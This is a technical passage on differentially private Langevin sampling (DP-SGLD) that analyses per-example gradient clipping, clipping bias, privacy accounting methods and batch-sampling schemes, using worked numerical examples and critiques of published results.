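Ordinary deep-learning code often clips the gradient of a whole batch so that one bad step cannot ruin a training run, but this gives almost no privacy. Suppose the model has one weight, the planned batch size is B = 2, the clipping threshold is C = 1, and the two examples have gradients 0.6 and −20. The batch average is −9.7, which clipping shortens to −1. Without the second person's example, the sum is still divided by B, which gives 0.3, so that person moves the result by 1.3. In the worst case, one person could move it by 2C = 2. Clipping each example first gives (0.6 − 1)/2 = −0.2 with the second person and 0.3 without, a difference of 0.5, and no one can move the average by more than C/B. Batch clipping therefore needs 2B times as much noise for the same guarantee, or 512 times as much at B = 256.

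Per-example clipping also replaces the Lipschitz condition of Wang and colleagues, which assumes that a constant L bounds every example's gradient. Chen, Wu and Hong (2020), in *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD*, point out that for deep networks this constant is often neither known nor computable, because it is a worst case over all examples and all weights. Li and colleagues describe clipping as a way to meet the condition. This is correct for the privacy proof, but clipping leaves the loss itself as steep as before.

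### Choosing C

The choice of C affects the privacy loss only in DP-SGLD, because a larger C adds noise in DP-SGD but lowers σ in DP-SGLD. To measure this effect, we calculated ε for the earlier example (n = 60,000, B = 256 and η = 0.6) over 15 epochs at δ = 10⁻⁵, using the approximate privacy formula of Zhang and colleagues.

| C | DP-SGD with σ = 1.35: T | DP-SGD: ε | DP-SGLD with T = 1/2: σ | DP-SGLD: ε |
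|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.79 | 2.70 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1.35 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 3.0 |

Someone used to DP-SGD may treat C as a harmless tuning knob. In DP-SGLD, raising it from 1 to 2 nearly quadruples ε.

Once the privacy budget has fixed σ, rearranging the formula for σ gives the clipping norm C = (B/σ)√(2T/(nη)). To clip less at the same σ, the user has to raise the temperature T or lower the learning rate η. At σ = 1.35, cutting η from 0.6 to 0.15 allows C = 2, but the sampler then needs more steps to cover the same distance, and each step uses some of the privacy budget.

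Most published values of C were found by trial and error. Zhang and colleagues tried values from 0.5 to 5 on MNIST, and Li and colleagues suggest trying 0.1, 1 and 10. The effect of C depends on how it compares with the typical length of a gradient, which varies between networks and changes during training. A survey by Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, describes setting C to the 90th percentile of gradient lengths measured on public data. Trying several values on the private data and keeping the best one is riskier, because the choice can itself reveal private information.

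### Bias in the drift

Clipping shortens the longest gradients the most, so the scaling factor differs between examples. If clipping instead multiplied every gradient by the same factor s < 1, the drift would be −s∇U while the noise stayed the same. The sampler would then target exp(−sU/T), which is the original target at the higher temperature T/s, and a user who knew s could correct for this.

Chen and colleagues give two small examples of how clipping affects an optimiser. In the first, the loss is the average of (x − a)²/2 over three data points a = −3, −3 and 9, with C = 1. At the minimum, x = 1, the gradients are 4, 4 and −8. Clipping turns them into 1, 1 and −1, whose average of 1/3 pushes x away from the minimum. By our calculation, x settles at −2.5. The second example has data points −3 and 3. The clipped gradients cancel everywhere between −2 and 2, so an optimiser can stop anywhere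 in that range.

We worked out what a sampler would do with the same data. Clipping the gradient of (x − a)²/2 gives the gradient of the Huber loss, which is quadratic within a distance C of a and linear beyond it. With a flat prior, T = 1, full batches and very small steps, clipped SGLD therefore samples from exp(−sum of Huber losses). Integrating that density gives:

| Data | Posterior mean | Posterior variance | Clipped mean | Clipped variance |
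|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −3, 9 | 1 | 0.33 | −2.14 | 1.30 |
| −3, 3 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 4.05 |

These cases are extreme because C is well below most of the gradient norms, but they show that clipping can distort the mean and the variance separately. In the second row, the mean is exactly right but the variance is eight times too large.

Chen and colleagues cite a result that clipping in generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, is equivalent to changing to a Huber-type loss. The clipped sampler then targets the posterior of a model that gives outliers less weight. For a deep network there is generally no such loss. The earlier derivation of the stationary density needed the flow J to vanish everywhere, which is possible only if the drift is the gradient of some function, and a sum of clipped gradients from a deep network usually isn't. An unclipped Gaussian prior still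 keeps the weights from diverging, so the sampler converges to some distribution, but nobody has a formula for it.

Chen and colleagues proved that clipping does little harm to an optimiser if the individual gradients scatter symmetrically around the full gradient. The average clipped gradient then still points broadly downhill, with a strength that depends on how many examples lie within C/4 of the full gradient. They projected gradients from two real datasets onto random pairs of dimensions and found that the projections became nearly symmetric soon after training began. This is some reassurance about the bias on real data, though random low-dimensional views of high-dimensional data often look symmetric anyway. Symmetry also preserves only the direction of the drift, and a sampler needs the right strength too. In the earlier example, the variance was wrong even though the data points −3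 and 3 are symmetric around zero.

Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023) proved in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* that, under the standard assumption about gradient noise, bias can keep clipped SGD from ever reaching the optimum, however small the steps. This matters for SGLD because the usual way to reduce its errors is to take smaller steps. A larger C does reduce the bias. In *Differentially Private Clipped-SGD* (2025), the leading bias term for gradient noise with finite variance is proportional to 1/C once C is large enough. The convergence bound in *Curvature-Aware Clipping* (2026) also has a clipping term, separate from the terms for optimisation and noise, that shrinks as C grows but does not vanish with more steps. But in DP-SGLD, doubling C to halve the bias also halves σ.

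### The dispute over the posterior

Li and colleagues argue that clipping is equivalent to an adaptive step size, as in preconditioned SGLD, which takes steps of different sizes in different directions. They conclude that clipping does not change the convergence rate. Heller and Fetaya reply that clipping changes the algorithm's properties and that it is not obvious whether the clipped algorithm converges to the posterior.

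Clipping differs from reducing the step size because it shortens the gradients without changing the noise. Multiplying a Langevin sampler's step size by s scales both the drift and the noise variance by s, which keeps the temperature constant. If s depends on the weights, the drift also needs a correction term. Scaling the noise to match the clipping would mean setting it from the private gradients, which would undermine the privacy accounting. The clipping factor also differs from one example to the next, so no single step size reproduces its effect.

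Even a true adaptive step size can bias the samples. *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods* (2024) examined several samplers with such step sizes on a standard normal target. The bias could be so large that the sampled density had a deep dip where the target has its peak.

Convergence theory for SGLD, including the results that Li and colleagues extend, also assumes an unbiased estimate of the gradient. Paulin (2026) makes the same assumption in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* to prove bounds on the long-run error of SGLD. A clipped gradient does not meet this condition, so the bounds don't apply to it. We think Heller and Fetaya have the stronger argument.

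Clipping doesn't always cause a large error. Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation*, compared clipped and unclipped SGLD with an exact posterior in a linear regression with 1,000 data points and 20 parameters. Clipping moved the samples further from the posterior in 15 of 16 settings, mostly by a little. With a batch of 32 and the larger of two step sizes, the KL divergence, which measures the mismatch between the samples and the posterior, was 3.54 with clipping and 2.44 without. With full batches and the smaller step size, it was 0.061 with clipping and 0.052 without, about the size of the sampling error. In a logistic regression, clipping helped considerably at small batch sizes, where plain SGLD sometimes diverged.

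Mensch and colleagues clip each coordinate of the batch gradient, which offers no useful privacy. Their threshold on the gradient grows like 1/√η as the step size η shrinks, so clipping has less and less effect and the sampler approaches the correct diffusion. They also show that clipping the whole update, including the noise, fails even in that limit because it cuts the noise variance roughly in half. DP-SGLD avoids this second problem by clipping before it adds noise, but its threshold C normally stays constant, so the effect of clipping doesn't vanish as the steps shrink.

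DP-SGLD could copy their schedule by increasing C in proportion to 1/√η, which would keep σ the same at every step. In the earlier example, C would increase from 1 to 2 as η fell from 0.6 to 0.15, and σ would stay at 1.35 instead of rising to 2.70. By this reasoning, a private sampler could gradually remove its clipping bias. However, later steps would no longer become more private, so a fixed privacy budget would run out before the bias vanished. We know of no published test of this schedule.

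### What the convergence theorem assumes

*Differentially Private Bayesian Neural Networks on Accuracy, Privacy and Reliability* contains the main convergence theorem for DP-SGLD itself. The theorem gives a rate of K^(−1/4), but its proof relies on the misprinted σ. Even with a repaired proof, the theorem would concern only how close the weights come, at the best moment of the run, to a point where the gradient vanishes. It does not describe the distribution of the weights, so it could not settle the dispute over the posterior.

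Its two assumptions about gradients also need checking. The first is that gradient noise is symmetric. The work by Chen and colleagues described above supports this, but in their experiments it did not hold at initialisation. It is also doubtful late in training, when a classifier gets most examples right and a few badly wrong. Most gradients are then tiny and a few are large, and the large ones may not be symmetrically distributed.

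The second assumption is that every example's gradient is longer than C at every step. Zhang and colleagues justify this with experiments on language models, where very small clipping norms gave the best accuracy. On MNIST they used C = 1.5, where the assumption is hard to believe. If a classifier gives the correct digit a probability of 0.99 and the input to its last layer has length 10, the gradient for that layer has length between 0.10 and 0.14. The other layers add to this, but the whole gradient goes to zero as the probability approaches one. A network that fits its data well will therefore violate the assumption for most examples.

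Where the assumption does hold, it makes the Bayesian interpretation worse. If clipping shortens every gradient to length C, the sampler's drift depends on the direction of each example's gradient but not on its original size. In the model with one unknown mean and normal errors, the clipped drift is C times the difference between the number of observations above the current value and the number below it. This drift is zero at the median of the data, whereas the posterior is centred on the mean.

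The misprinted σ also affects a remark attached to the theorem, where Zhang and colleagues state that the privacy parameter μ grows like K^0.75 with the usual DP-SGD schedule and like √K with theirs. Their privacy theorem, which has the correct σ, gives K^(1/4) and K^(1/6) for the same schedules.

### Computing the clipped gradients

Deep-learning software is fast because it processes a batch as one large matrix calculation and returns only the summed gradient. Clipping requires the length of each example's gradient before the sum. Looping over the examples provides these lengths but wastes most of a graphics processor's capacity. Lee and Kifer (2020), in *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping*, report a slowdown of up to 100 times, while Bao and Bindschaedler cite 10 to 30 times for an epoch of DP-SGD. Storing all the gradients at once is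 faster but takes memory proportional to the batch size times the model size.

Lee and Kifer avoid most of this cost, because clipping needs only the lengths of the gradients. In a dense layer, let a be the input vector for one example and b the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. The weight gradient is the matrix of all products of an entry of a with an entry of b, and its length is ‖a‖·‖b‖. With a = (3, 4) and b = (1, 2, 2), the length is 5 × 3 = 15, and there is no need to write down the six products. Ordinary backpropagation already computes a and b. The procedure is then:

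1. Run a backward pass and compute each example's squared gradient length, layer by layer. Add up the layers and take the square root.
2. Multiply each example's loss by min(1, C/length), treating this weight as a constant.
3. Run a second backward pass on the weighted sum of the losses, and add the noise.

The result is exactly the sum of the clipped gradients. Lee and Kifer measured speed-ups of 54 to 94 times over the naive loop at a batch size of 128.

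Clipping is harder for text because every token contributes to the gradient of the same weights. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) compares two exact methods. Fast gradient clipping forms one example's gradient for one layer at a time. Ghost clipping uses products between pairs of tokens, so its memory grows with the square of the text length. For the largest layer of a Llama model with a billion parameters, which has 8,192 × 2,048 weights, the paper's formulas give about 16.8 million numbers per example for fast gradient clipping. Ghost clipping needs only 0.5 million for a text of 512 tokens, but 33.6 million for 4,096 tokens. *Memory-Efficient Differentially Private Training with Gradient Random Projection* (2025) notes that ghost clipping also does not reduce the memory used by an optimiser such as Adam. DP-SGLD takes plain steps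 and does not use this optimiser memory, but it has to store its sampled weights.

Ullah and colleagues proposed estimating gradient lengths from random projections, which cut peak memory for that layer by 39%. If an estimate is too low, the clipped gradient can still be longer than C, and an ordinary accountant would understate the privacy loss. They therefore derived a new privacy analysis, which at ε = 0.7 requires a noise multiplier of 4.35 instead of 4.07. A DP-SGLD user, whose noise is fixed, would have to reduce C by about 6%.

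Fast methods can also miscalculate a gradient's length when a model uses the same weights in two places. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) points out that these methods usually assume squared lengths add up across groups of parameters. Many language models share one matrix between the input and output layers, so the matrix's true gradient is the sum of two contributions. If both have length 1 and point the same way, the true length is 2, but adding the squared lengths and taking the square root gives √2. The clipped gradient could then be 41% longer than the clipping threshold C.

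Layers that mix examples are a worse problem. Batch normalisation rescales each example's activations using the mean and variance of the whole batch, so adding one person changes everybody's gradient. In a batch of 256, each of the other 255 clipped gradients could change by up to 2C, and the sum of all 256 by up to 511C. Private training usually replaces batch normalisation with group normalisation, which uses only the example's own activations. Training on random variations of an image is fine if the code averages their gradients before clipping, so that each person still contributes one vector of length at most C.

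Because DP-SGLD is DP-SGD with a particular σ, it can use the same software. Zhang and colleagues used Opacus, an open-source PyTorch library, and reported 10 seconds per epoch on MNIST for both methods. Another of their private Bayesian methods could not use the fast norm computation and took 480 seconds. Ullah and colleagues count Opacus among the production libraries for private training.

### Other ways to clip

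A clipping rule preserves the privacy guarantee if each person's contribution has a known maximum length and the rule depends on private data only through quantities that already have privacy noise. Several alternatives meet both conditions, but most make the sampler harder to interpret.

Adaptive clipping changes C during training. A schedule fixed in advance, such as a linear decrease to half the initial value, adds no privacy loss. Setting C from a quantile of the actual gradient lengths does add privacy loss, and separate noise must be added to the quantile. In DP-SGLD, σ changes whenever C does, so the privacy accounting must use the value of σ at every step. *FlashDP* (2025) clips each layer separately, with its own threshold and noise scale. If DP-SGLD clips this way but keeps its uniform noise, the privacy analysis must set C to the square root of the sum of the squared layer thresholds.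 Using different noise in each layer would give each layer a different temperature.

Automatic clipping divides every gradient by its length plus a small constant γ. The result is always shorter than 1, so the privacy guarantee holds with C = 1. However, this also lengthens short gradients. With γ = 0.01, a gradient of length 0.01 becomes 50 times longer, so examples that the model already fits well have far too much influence for a posterior sampler. Global clipping, as Bao and Bindschaedler call it, leaves short gradients unchanged and discards long ones. This also bounds each example's contribution, and Zhang and colleagues mention that it greatly improved calibration in ordinary private networks, but a sampler that uses it would ignore the examples that the model fits worst.

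*Curvature-Aware Clipping* rescales each example's gradient before clipping it, so that directions in which gradients are usually large don't dominate its norm. The method learns the rescaling only from gradients that already contain privacy noise, which counts as postprocessing and so preserves the privacy guarantee. But noise that is uniform in the rescaled coordinates is uneven in the original ones, so it can't be described by a single temperature.

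Chen and colleagues suggest adding noise to each gradient before clipping, which makes the gradients more symmetric and provably reduces the bias. This noise does not provide privacy by itself, so the usual noise after clipping is still necessary. Knolle and colleagues use the same idea in their Langevin method. We tried it on the data points −3, −3 and 9, with noise of standard deviation 10 before clipping at C = 1. The drift then vanishes at about 0.78, which is close to the correct value of 1, whereas without the added noise it vanishes at −2.5. But the drift around that point is only about 7% as strong as it should be, so a sampler set to T = 1 behaves as if T were about 15. An optimiser can make up for the weak drift with a larger learning rate, but a private sampler would also have to reduce its noise to restore the temperature, and would lose much of its privacy.

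Claims of better accuracy for new clipping rules deserve some caution. Bao and Bindschaedler re-ran 11 recent techniques for private training, including clipping methods. They reproduced all the original results, but only 7 of the 11 techniques gave the full improvement claimed for them on other datasets or networks.

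## Computing the total privacy loss

Clipping limits how much one person's data can change a single update, but a published ε has to cover all K updates. A privacy accountant computes this total. Rényi accounting and numerical composition give upper bounds on ε. The Gaussian formula is quicker and easier to interpret, but it is an approximation and can underestimate ε.

We continue with the earlier example, in which n = 60,000, B = 256, C = 1, η = 0.6 and T = 1/2, so σ = 1.35. Fifteen epochs take K = 15 × 60,000/256 ≈ 3,516 steps. Unless we state otherwise, we assume add/remove adjacency and Poisson sampling, in which each example enters each batch independently.

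### The Gaussian formula

Suppose an attacker knows everything except whether one person's record is in the data. After subtracting what they know and dividing by the noise level, they see one number z per step. If the person is absent, z follows N(0,1). If the person is present, z follows N(1/σ, 1) with probability q and N(0,1) otherwise. The ratio of the two densities is

1 + q(r − 1), with r = exp(z/σ − 1/(2σ²)).

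When the person is absent, r has mean 1 and variance e^(1/σ²) − 1. For small q, the logarithm of the ratio is close to q(r − 1), so each step adds about q²(e^(1/σ²) − 1) to the variance of the privacy loss. Over many steps, the central limit theorem makes the total roughly normal. Telling N(0,1) from N(μ,1) also gives a normally distributed privacy loss, with variance μ². Setting the variances equal gives

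μ ≈ q√(K(e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

An algorithm for which this comparison holds is μ-GDP. To convert μ to (ε, δ), use the exact formula for one Gaussian release with 1/μ in place of σ:

δ = Φ̄(ε/μ − μ/2) − e^ε · Φ̄(ε/μ + μ/2).

In the example, 1/σ² = 0.549 and e^0.549 − 1 = 0.732, so μ ≈ 0.00427 × √(3,516 × 0.732) = 0.216. At ε = 0.79, the conversion gives δ = Φ̄(3.54) − 2.20 × Φ̄(3.76) ≈ 1.99 × 10⁻⁴ − 1.89 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵. Setting T = 1, which targets the ordinary posterior, halves 1/σ² to 0.275. Then e^0.275 − 1 = 0.316, μ ≈ 0.00427 × √(3,516 × 0.316) = 0.142, and ε ≈ 0.50 at the same δ.

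The approximation is good when K is large, q is small and σ is not too small. The condition on σ matters because the average of r², which equals e^(1/σ²), comes mostly from values of z near 2/σ. When σ = 1.35, 2/σ is about 1.5, and values near that are common. When σ = 0.5, it is 4, and z exceeds 4 only about once in 30,000 steps. A run of 3,516 steps will usually contain no such value, so the total is far from normal. Accuracy is also worse when δ is very small, because δ then depends on the extreme tail, where the normal approximation is weakest.

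### Rényi accounting and numerical composition

The moments accountant, which Abadi and colleagues introduced with DP-SGD, tracks a high moment of the density ratio instead of assuming normality. Rényi differential privacy is the general framework that later absorbed it. For an integer order α above 1, the moment for one step is

A = Σ_{j=0}^{α} (α choose j)(1 − q)^{α−j} q^j e^{j(j−1)/(2σ²)}.

The logarithms of these moments add up over the steps. A standard conversion then gives the guarantee

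ε = (K·log A − log δ − log α)/(α − 1) + log((α − 1)/α).

Every order gives a valid bound, so the accountant computes the bound at many orders and keeps the smallest one. In the example, the best integer order is 18, where log A = 0.00218 and K·log A = 7.67. The bound is (7.67 + 11.51 − 2.89)/17 − 0.057 = 0.90. At T = 1, the best order is 28 and the bound is 0.56.

| Setting | σ | μ | ε, Gaussian formula | ε, Rényi upper bound |
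|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1, T = 1 | 1.91 | 0.142 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| C = 1, T = 1/2 | 1.35 | 0.216 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| C = 2, T = 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.716 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

The Gaussian formula can be too low by at most 0.06 in the first row and 0.11 in the second. In the third row the values are much further apart, so we would not quote 3.0 as a guarantee.

Numerical composition narrows the gap. It uses the whole distribution of the privacy loss Y when the person is present, and δ is the average of max(0, 1 − e^{ε−Y}) over that distribution. Losses add from step to step, so the distribution of the total is the convolution of the single-step distributions. Each distribution is placed on a fine grid, and the convolutions are computed with the fast Fourier transform. Rounding every loss up to the next grid point and adding a bound on the remaining numerical error gives a strict upper bound on δ.

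Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz (2021), in *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy*, compared the three approaches on DP-SGD with q = 0.001, σ = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁷. The Rényi accountant significantly overestimated ε and the Gaussian formula significantly underestimated it, while their upper and lower bounds nearly coincided. They also proved that their method covers adaptive sequences, which training needs because each gradient depends on the earlier weights. Their code is public, and we see little reason to use a less accurate method for a final reported figure. *Edgeworth Accountant* (2022) offers a faster alternative, a refined normal approximation that, unlike the plain Gaussian formula, comes with error bounds for a finite number of steps.

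For their MNIST run, Zhang and colleagues report ε = 0.861 from the Gaussian formula and 0.989 from the moments accountant. They call both valid upper bounds and recommend taking the smaller, but the Gaussian formula is not an upper bound. They also observed that it always gave the smaller number, so their rule would always select the figure without a guarantee. For this run, 0.989 is the figure to cite. The difference is small here, but the same rule could be seriously misleading at low noise.

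### When the learning rate changes

In DP-SGLD, σ changes whenever η does. The variance argument still works if each step contributes its own term:

μ² ≈ q² Σ_k (e^(1/σ_k²) − 1), with 1/σ_k² = nη_kC²/(2TB²).

Knolle and colleagues use the same idea. They compute a separate μ for each step and take the square root of the sum of squares. Suppose the example run cuts η from 0.6 to 0.15 halfway through. Each of the first 1,758 steps contributes 0.732 inside the sum, and each later step contributes 0.147, so the second half accounts for only 17% of μ². By our calculation, μ falls from 0.216 to 0.168 and ε from 0.79 to 0.60.

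*Computing Differential Privacy Guarantees for Heterogeneous Compositions Using FFT* (Koskela and Honkela, 2021) gives a strict bound by extending numerical composition to steps that differ. In one test with 20 steps, refining the grid from 100,000 to 100 million points changed δ only from 2.379 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.350 × 10⁻⁵. The method needs more computation when every step is different. If the learning rate decays smoothly, a simple way to reduce the computation is to divide the run into blocks and use the smallest σ in each block for all its steps. The result is still an upper bound, because less noise never improves privacy.

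Ge and colleagues prove a privacy theorem for clipped SGLD with any sequence of learning rates. They describe privacy by a trade-off function f, which gives the lowest possible rate of missed detections for each rate of false alarms. Write G_m for the trade-off function of N(0,1) against N(m,1), S_q for the operator that accounts for random batches, and ⊗ for composition. Their Theorem 2 states that the whole run satisfies

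f = S_q(G_{m₁}) ⊗ S_q(G_{m₂}) ⊗ … ⊗ S_q(G_{m_K}), with m_k = C√(2nη_k/T)/B = 2/σ_k.

This part holds exactly for any finite run, but evaluating it takes numerical work. The second part of the theorem gives a limit. If q goes to zero, the m_k stay bounded and q² Σ χ(m_k) approaches μ²/2, then the guarantee approaches μ-GDP, where

χ(m) = e^{m²}Φ(3m/2) + 3Φ(−m/2) − 2

and Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Like the simpler Gaussian formula, this limit is an approximation for any actual run.

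Their Corollary 3 simplifies the limit when most steps are individually very private. In the symbols used here, it becomes

μ² ≈ 2C² Σ_k η_k/(nT).

Ge and colleagues estimate the sum of the learning rates for two schedules. If η_k = c(k + t₀)^(−ν) with ν between 0 and 1, the sum is about cK^(1−ν)/(1 − ν). If η_k = η₀(1 − k/K)^ν with ν positive, the sum is about η₀K/(1 + ν).

### The small-step rule

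A similar rule for add/remove adjacency and Poisson batches follows directly from the Gaussian formula. When 1/σ_k² is small, e^(1/σ_k²) − 1 is close to 1/σ_k², so

μ² ≈ (B²/n²) Σ_k nη_kC²/(2TB²) = C² Σ_k η_k/(2nT).

The batch size cancels, leaving the sum of the learning rates, which measures how long the Langevin diffusion has run. As long as the steps are small, the privacy loss therefore depends on this simulated time and not on the number of steps.

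The version from Ge and colleagues has a μ twice as large, and so a μ² four times as large, because it defines adjacency by replacement, which doubles the sensitivity.

In the example, the learning rates sum to about 2,110, so the small-step rule gives μ ≈ √(2,110/60,000) = 0.188 and ε ≈ 0.68. The Gaussian formula gave μ = 0.216 and ε = 0.79. The small-step rule always gives a lower μ than the Gaussian formula because e^x − 1 is larger than x. The difference is about 5% when σ is 2.2, so we would use the rule only for planning, and only when σ is above 2.

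The corresponding error is much larger under replacement. Corollary 3 would give μ ≈ 0.375 for the example, but it assumes that m = 2/σ is small, and here m = 1.48. The full limit in Theorem 2 gives χ(1.48) ≈ 7.57 and μ ≈ √(2 × 0.0640 × 7.57) = 0.98, where 0.0640 is q²K. This is 4.5 times the add/remove value of 0.216, so doubling the add/remove μ would greatly underestimate the replacement value here.

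Part of this large increase is real and part comes from the proof. Ge and colleagues use batches of a fixed size, so leaving one person out of a batch brings someone else in. Suppose every clipped gradient in one dataset has length C and points in the same direction, and the neighbouring dataset is identical except that one person's gradient is reversed. The sum is then the same for every batch from the first dataset, but in the second it shifts by 2C whenever the batch includes that person. This is the add/remove problem with half the noise, so μ = q√(K(e^(4/σ²) − 1)) = 0.72, and no proof could bring the limit below this value for these batches.

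The remaining gap, from 0.72 to 0.98, comes from the operator S_q, which inflates μ by a factor of 1.38 here. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (Van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) explains that this factor can be as large as √2.

### Why larger batches help

In DP-SGD, larger batches weaken privacy when σ and the number of epochs are fixed, because each person takes part in a larger share of the steps. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for DP-SGLD and called it surprising. The table shows our calculation for the example, where we change only the batch size.

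| B | σ in DP-SGLD | μ, DP-SGLD, 15 epochs | μ, DP-SGLD, 3,516 steps | μ, DP-SGD with σ = 1.35, 15 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.67 | 0.506 | 0.358 | 0.153 |
| 256 | 1.35 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| 512 | 2.70 | 0.137 | 0.194 | 0.306 |
| 1,024 | 5.40 | 0.095 | 0.189 | 0.433 |

The small-step rule explains most of this. At a fixed η, DP-SGLD adds the same noise to the weights at every batch size. A larger batch reduces each person's influence on a step, because the gradient is averaged over more examples, but it also includes each person more often. These two effects cancel if the number of steps is fixed, which is why the fourth column levels off near 0.188. If the number of epochs is fixed instead, doubling B halves the number of steps and therefore the sum of the learning rates, so μ falls by a factor of about √2.

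At small batch sizes, σ can also drop below about 1. The exponential in the Gaussian formula then grows quickly, and a few badly protected steps dominate the total. Increasing the batch size from 128 to 256 examples avoids this, which is why privacy improves so much even with a fixed number of steps.

A run with B = 1,024 is more private over 15 epochs mainly because it stops after 879 steps and so simulates the diffusion for only a quarter as long. But the sampler may then still be far from its long-run distribution. Running it for the original 3,516 steps takes 60 epochs and brings μ back to 0.189.

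### Does SGLD allow more steps than DP-SGD?

Ge and colleagues remark that, at the same privacy level, SGLD permits substantially more iterations than conventional DP-SGD. In their example, the learning rate decays like k^(−ν) with ν between 1/2 and 1, the batch size grows like √n, and the clipping norm grows like √(log n). DP-SGD can then run for a number of steps on the order of n²/log n, and SGLD can run for that number raised to the power 1/(1 − ν), an exponent of 2.5 when ν = 0.6.

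The algebra is right, but the two algorithms don't add the same amount of noise. Ge and colleagues add noise with standard deviation η_k√(2/γ) to the DP-SGD update and √(2η_k/γ) to the SGLD update, with the same γ in both. When η_k is below 1, the SGLD noise is larger by a factor of 1/√η_k. At η = 0.01 it is ten times as large, and since μ² is proportional to K/σ² for large σ, SGLD can run for 100 times as many steps at the same μ. Multiplying σ by ten in DP-SGD would allow the same increase.

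Over the whole run, DP-SGD adds noise with total variance proportional to Σ η_k², which stays finite under this schedule, while SGLD's total variance is proportional to Σ η_k, which grows without limit. The additional steps therefore come from SGLD's noise schedule, not from a privacy advantage of Langevin sampling. DP-SGD could copy that schedule exactly by raising σ in proportion to 1/√η_k. The privacy calculation does not measure how the additional noise affects accuracy.

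### How the program forms its batches

All the figures for add/remove adjacency assume Poisson sampling. Most training code instead shuffles the data once per epoch and splits it into equal-sized batches. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) notes that state-of-the-art implementations of DP-SGD often shuffle but report privacy guarantees for Poisson sampling.

Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, measured the consequences. They used zero-out adjacency, which replaces a person's record with an empty one whose gradient is zero. It keeps the number of records fixed, as shuffling requires, and for Poisson sampling it is equivalent to add/remove. For one epoch of 10,000 steps at δ = 10⁻⁶, they found:

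| σ | ε, Poisson | ε, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

The figures for shuffling are lower bounds, so a better proof cannot remove the gap between shuffling and Poisson sampling. Shuffling leaks more because the other people's records can make it possible to infer which batch contains a particular person's record. For example, if everyone else's gradients point the same way and this person's does not, the batch containing this person's record has a different sum. Poisson sampling includes each record independently, so the other records carry no information about this person's participation.

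*Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extends the lower bounds to several epochs and gives an exact formula for batches in a fixed order. With a fixed order, each person takes part exactly once per epoch, so E epochs are equivalent to a single Gaussian release with noise multiplier σ/√E. In our example, this is 1.35/√15 = 0.348, which gives μ = 2.87 and ε ≈ 16. Shuffling is never less private than a fixed order, so ε ≈ 16 is also a valid guarantee for the shuffled run. The true value may be much lower, but 0.79 should not be quoted for a program that shuffles.

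The table shows how much the sampling scheme and the adjacency change the result for the example run at δ = 10⁻⁵. The first four rows are Gaussian approximations, and the last is exact for a fixed order. For the second row, we doubled μ because a replacement is a removal followed by an addition.

| Batches | Adjacency | μ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | add/remove | 0.216 | 0.79 |
| Poisson | replacement | at most 0.43 | 1.7 |
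| Fixed size, our worst-case example | replacement | at least 0.72 | 3.0 |
| Fixed size, Theorem 2 of Ge and colleagues | replacement | at most 0.98 | 4.3 |
| Fixed order, also valid for shuffling | zero-out | at most 2.87 | 16 |

Every row uses the same noise, clipping and number of steps. In their pseudocode, Zhang and colleagues draw each batch "uniformly at random" but do not specify whether its size is fixed, so a reader cannot tell from the pseudocode which row applies to their result.

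Poisson sampling is less convenient than shuffling because the batch size varies, which slows down some software and doesn't work on some hardware. Chua and colleagues solve this by setting a maximum batch size. They fill smaller batches with dummy examples of zero weight, drop examples at random from larger ones, and adjust the privacy analysis slightly. In our example the batch size has mean 256 and standard deviation 16, so batches would almost never exceed a maximum of 400. They found that models trained with Poisson batches performed about as well as models trained with shuffling at the same σ. With the correct accounting, shuffling was worse at small ε. We see no good reason to shuffle when aiming for a small ε.

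Random allocation, also called balls-and-bins sampling, is a newer alternative. In each epoch, every example independently goes into one of M batches. Each example is used exactly once per epoch, as with shuffling, but its batch reveals nothing about where the others went. Van Dijk and Ertan proved that, for fixed σ and a growing number of batches, the privacy of random allocation approaches √(E/M) · √(e^(1/σ²) − 1)-GDP over E epochs. This matches the Poisson sampling formula with q = 1/M and K = EM, so the earlier example would again have μ ≈ 0.216.

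The theorem doesn't show how quickly a real run approaches this limit. Van Dijk and Ertan also give an explicit bound for a single epoch, but it is loose. With σ = 1 and a target of δ = 0.01 at ε = 0, it requires about 1.14 million batches. The example has 234 batches per epoch and, by our calculation, doesn't meet the bound's conditions. They also cite an earlier result that no significant guarantee is possible when σ is below 1/√(2 ln M), which is 0.30 here.

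A practitioner would therefore use a numerical accountant for random allocation. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (2026) describes a recent one and reports that random allocation balances privacy and accuracy better than Poisson sampling in its applications. *Less Random, More Private* (2026) explains why this can happen at low noise. Under Poisson sampling, the number of times a person takes part is random. In our example it averages 15 with a standard deviation of about 3.9, and anyone who happens to take part 25 times is more exposed. Random allocation fixes the number, which removes this risk. The advantage doesn't necessarily hold at every ε, so a run with random allocation needs its own accounting. *Privacy Amplification Without Independence* (2026) examines where random allocation is at least as private as Poisson sampling.

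### Keeping several samples

As explained earlier, keeping or publishing many weight vectors from a single run does not change ε. Publishing only the last vector might justify a smaller ε, but showing this would require further assumptions.

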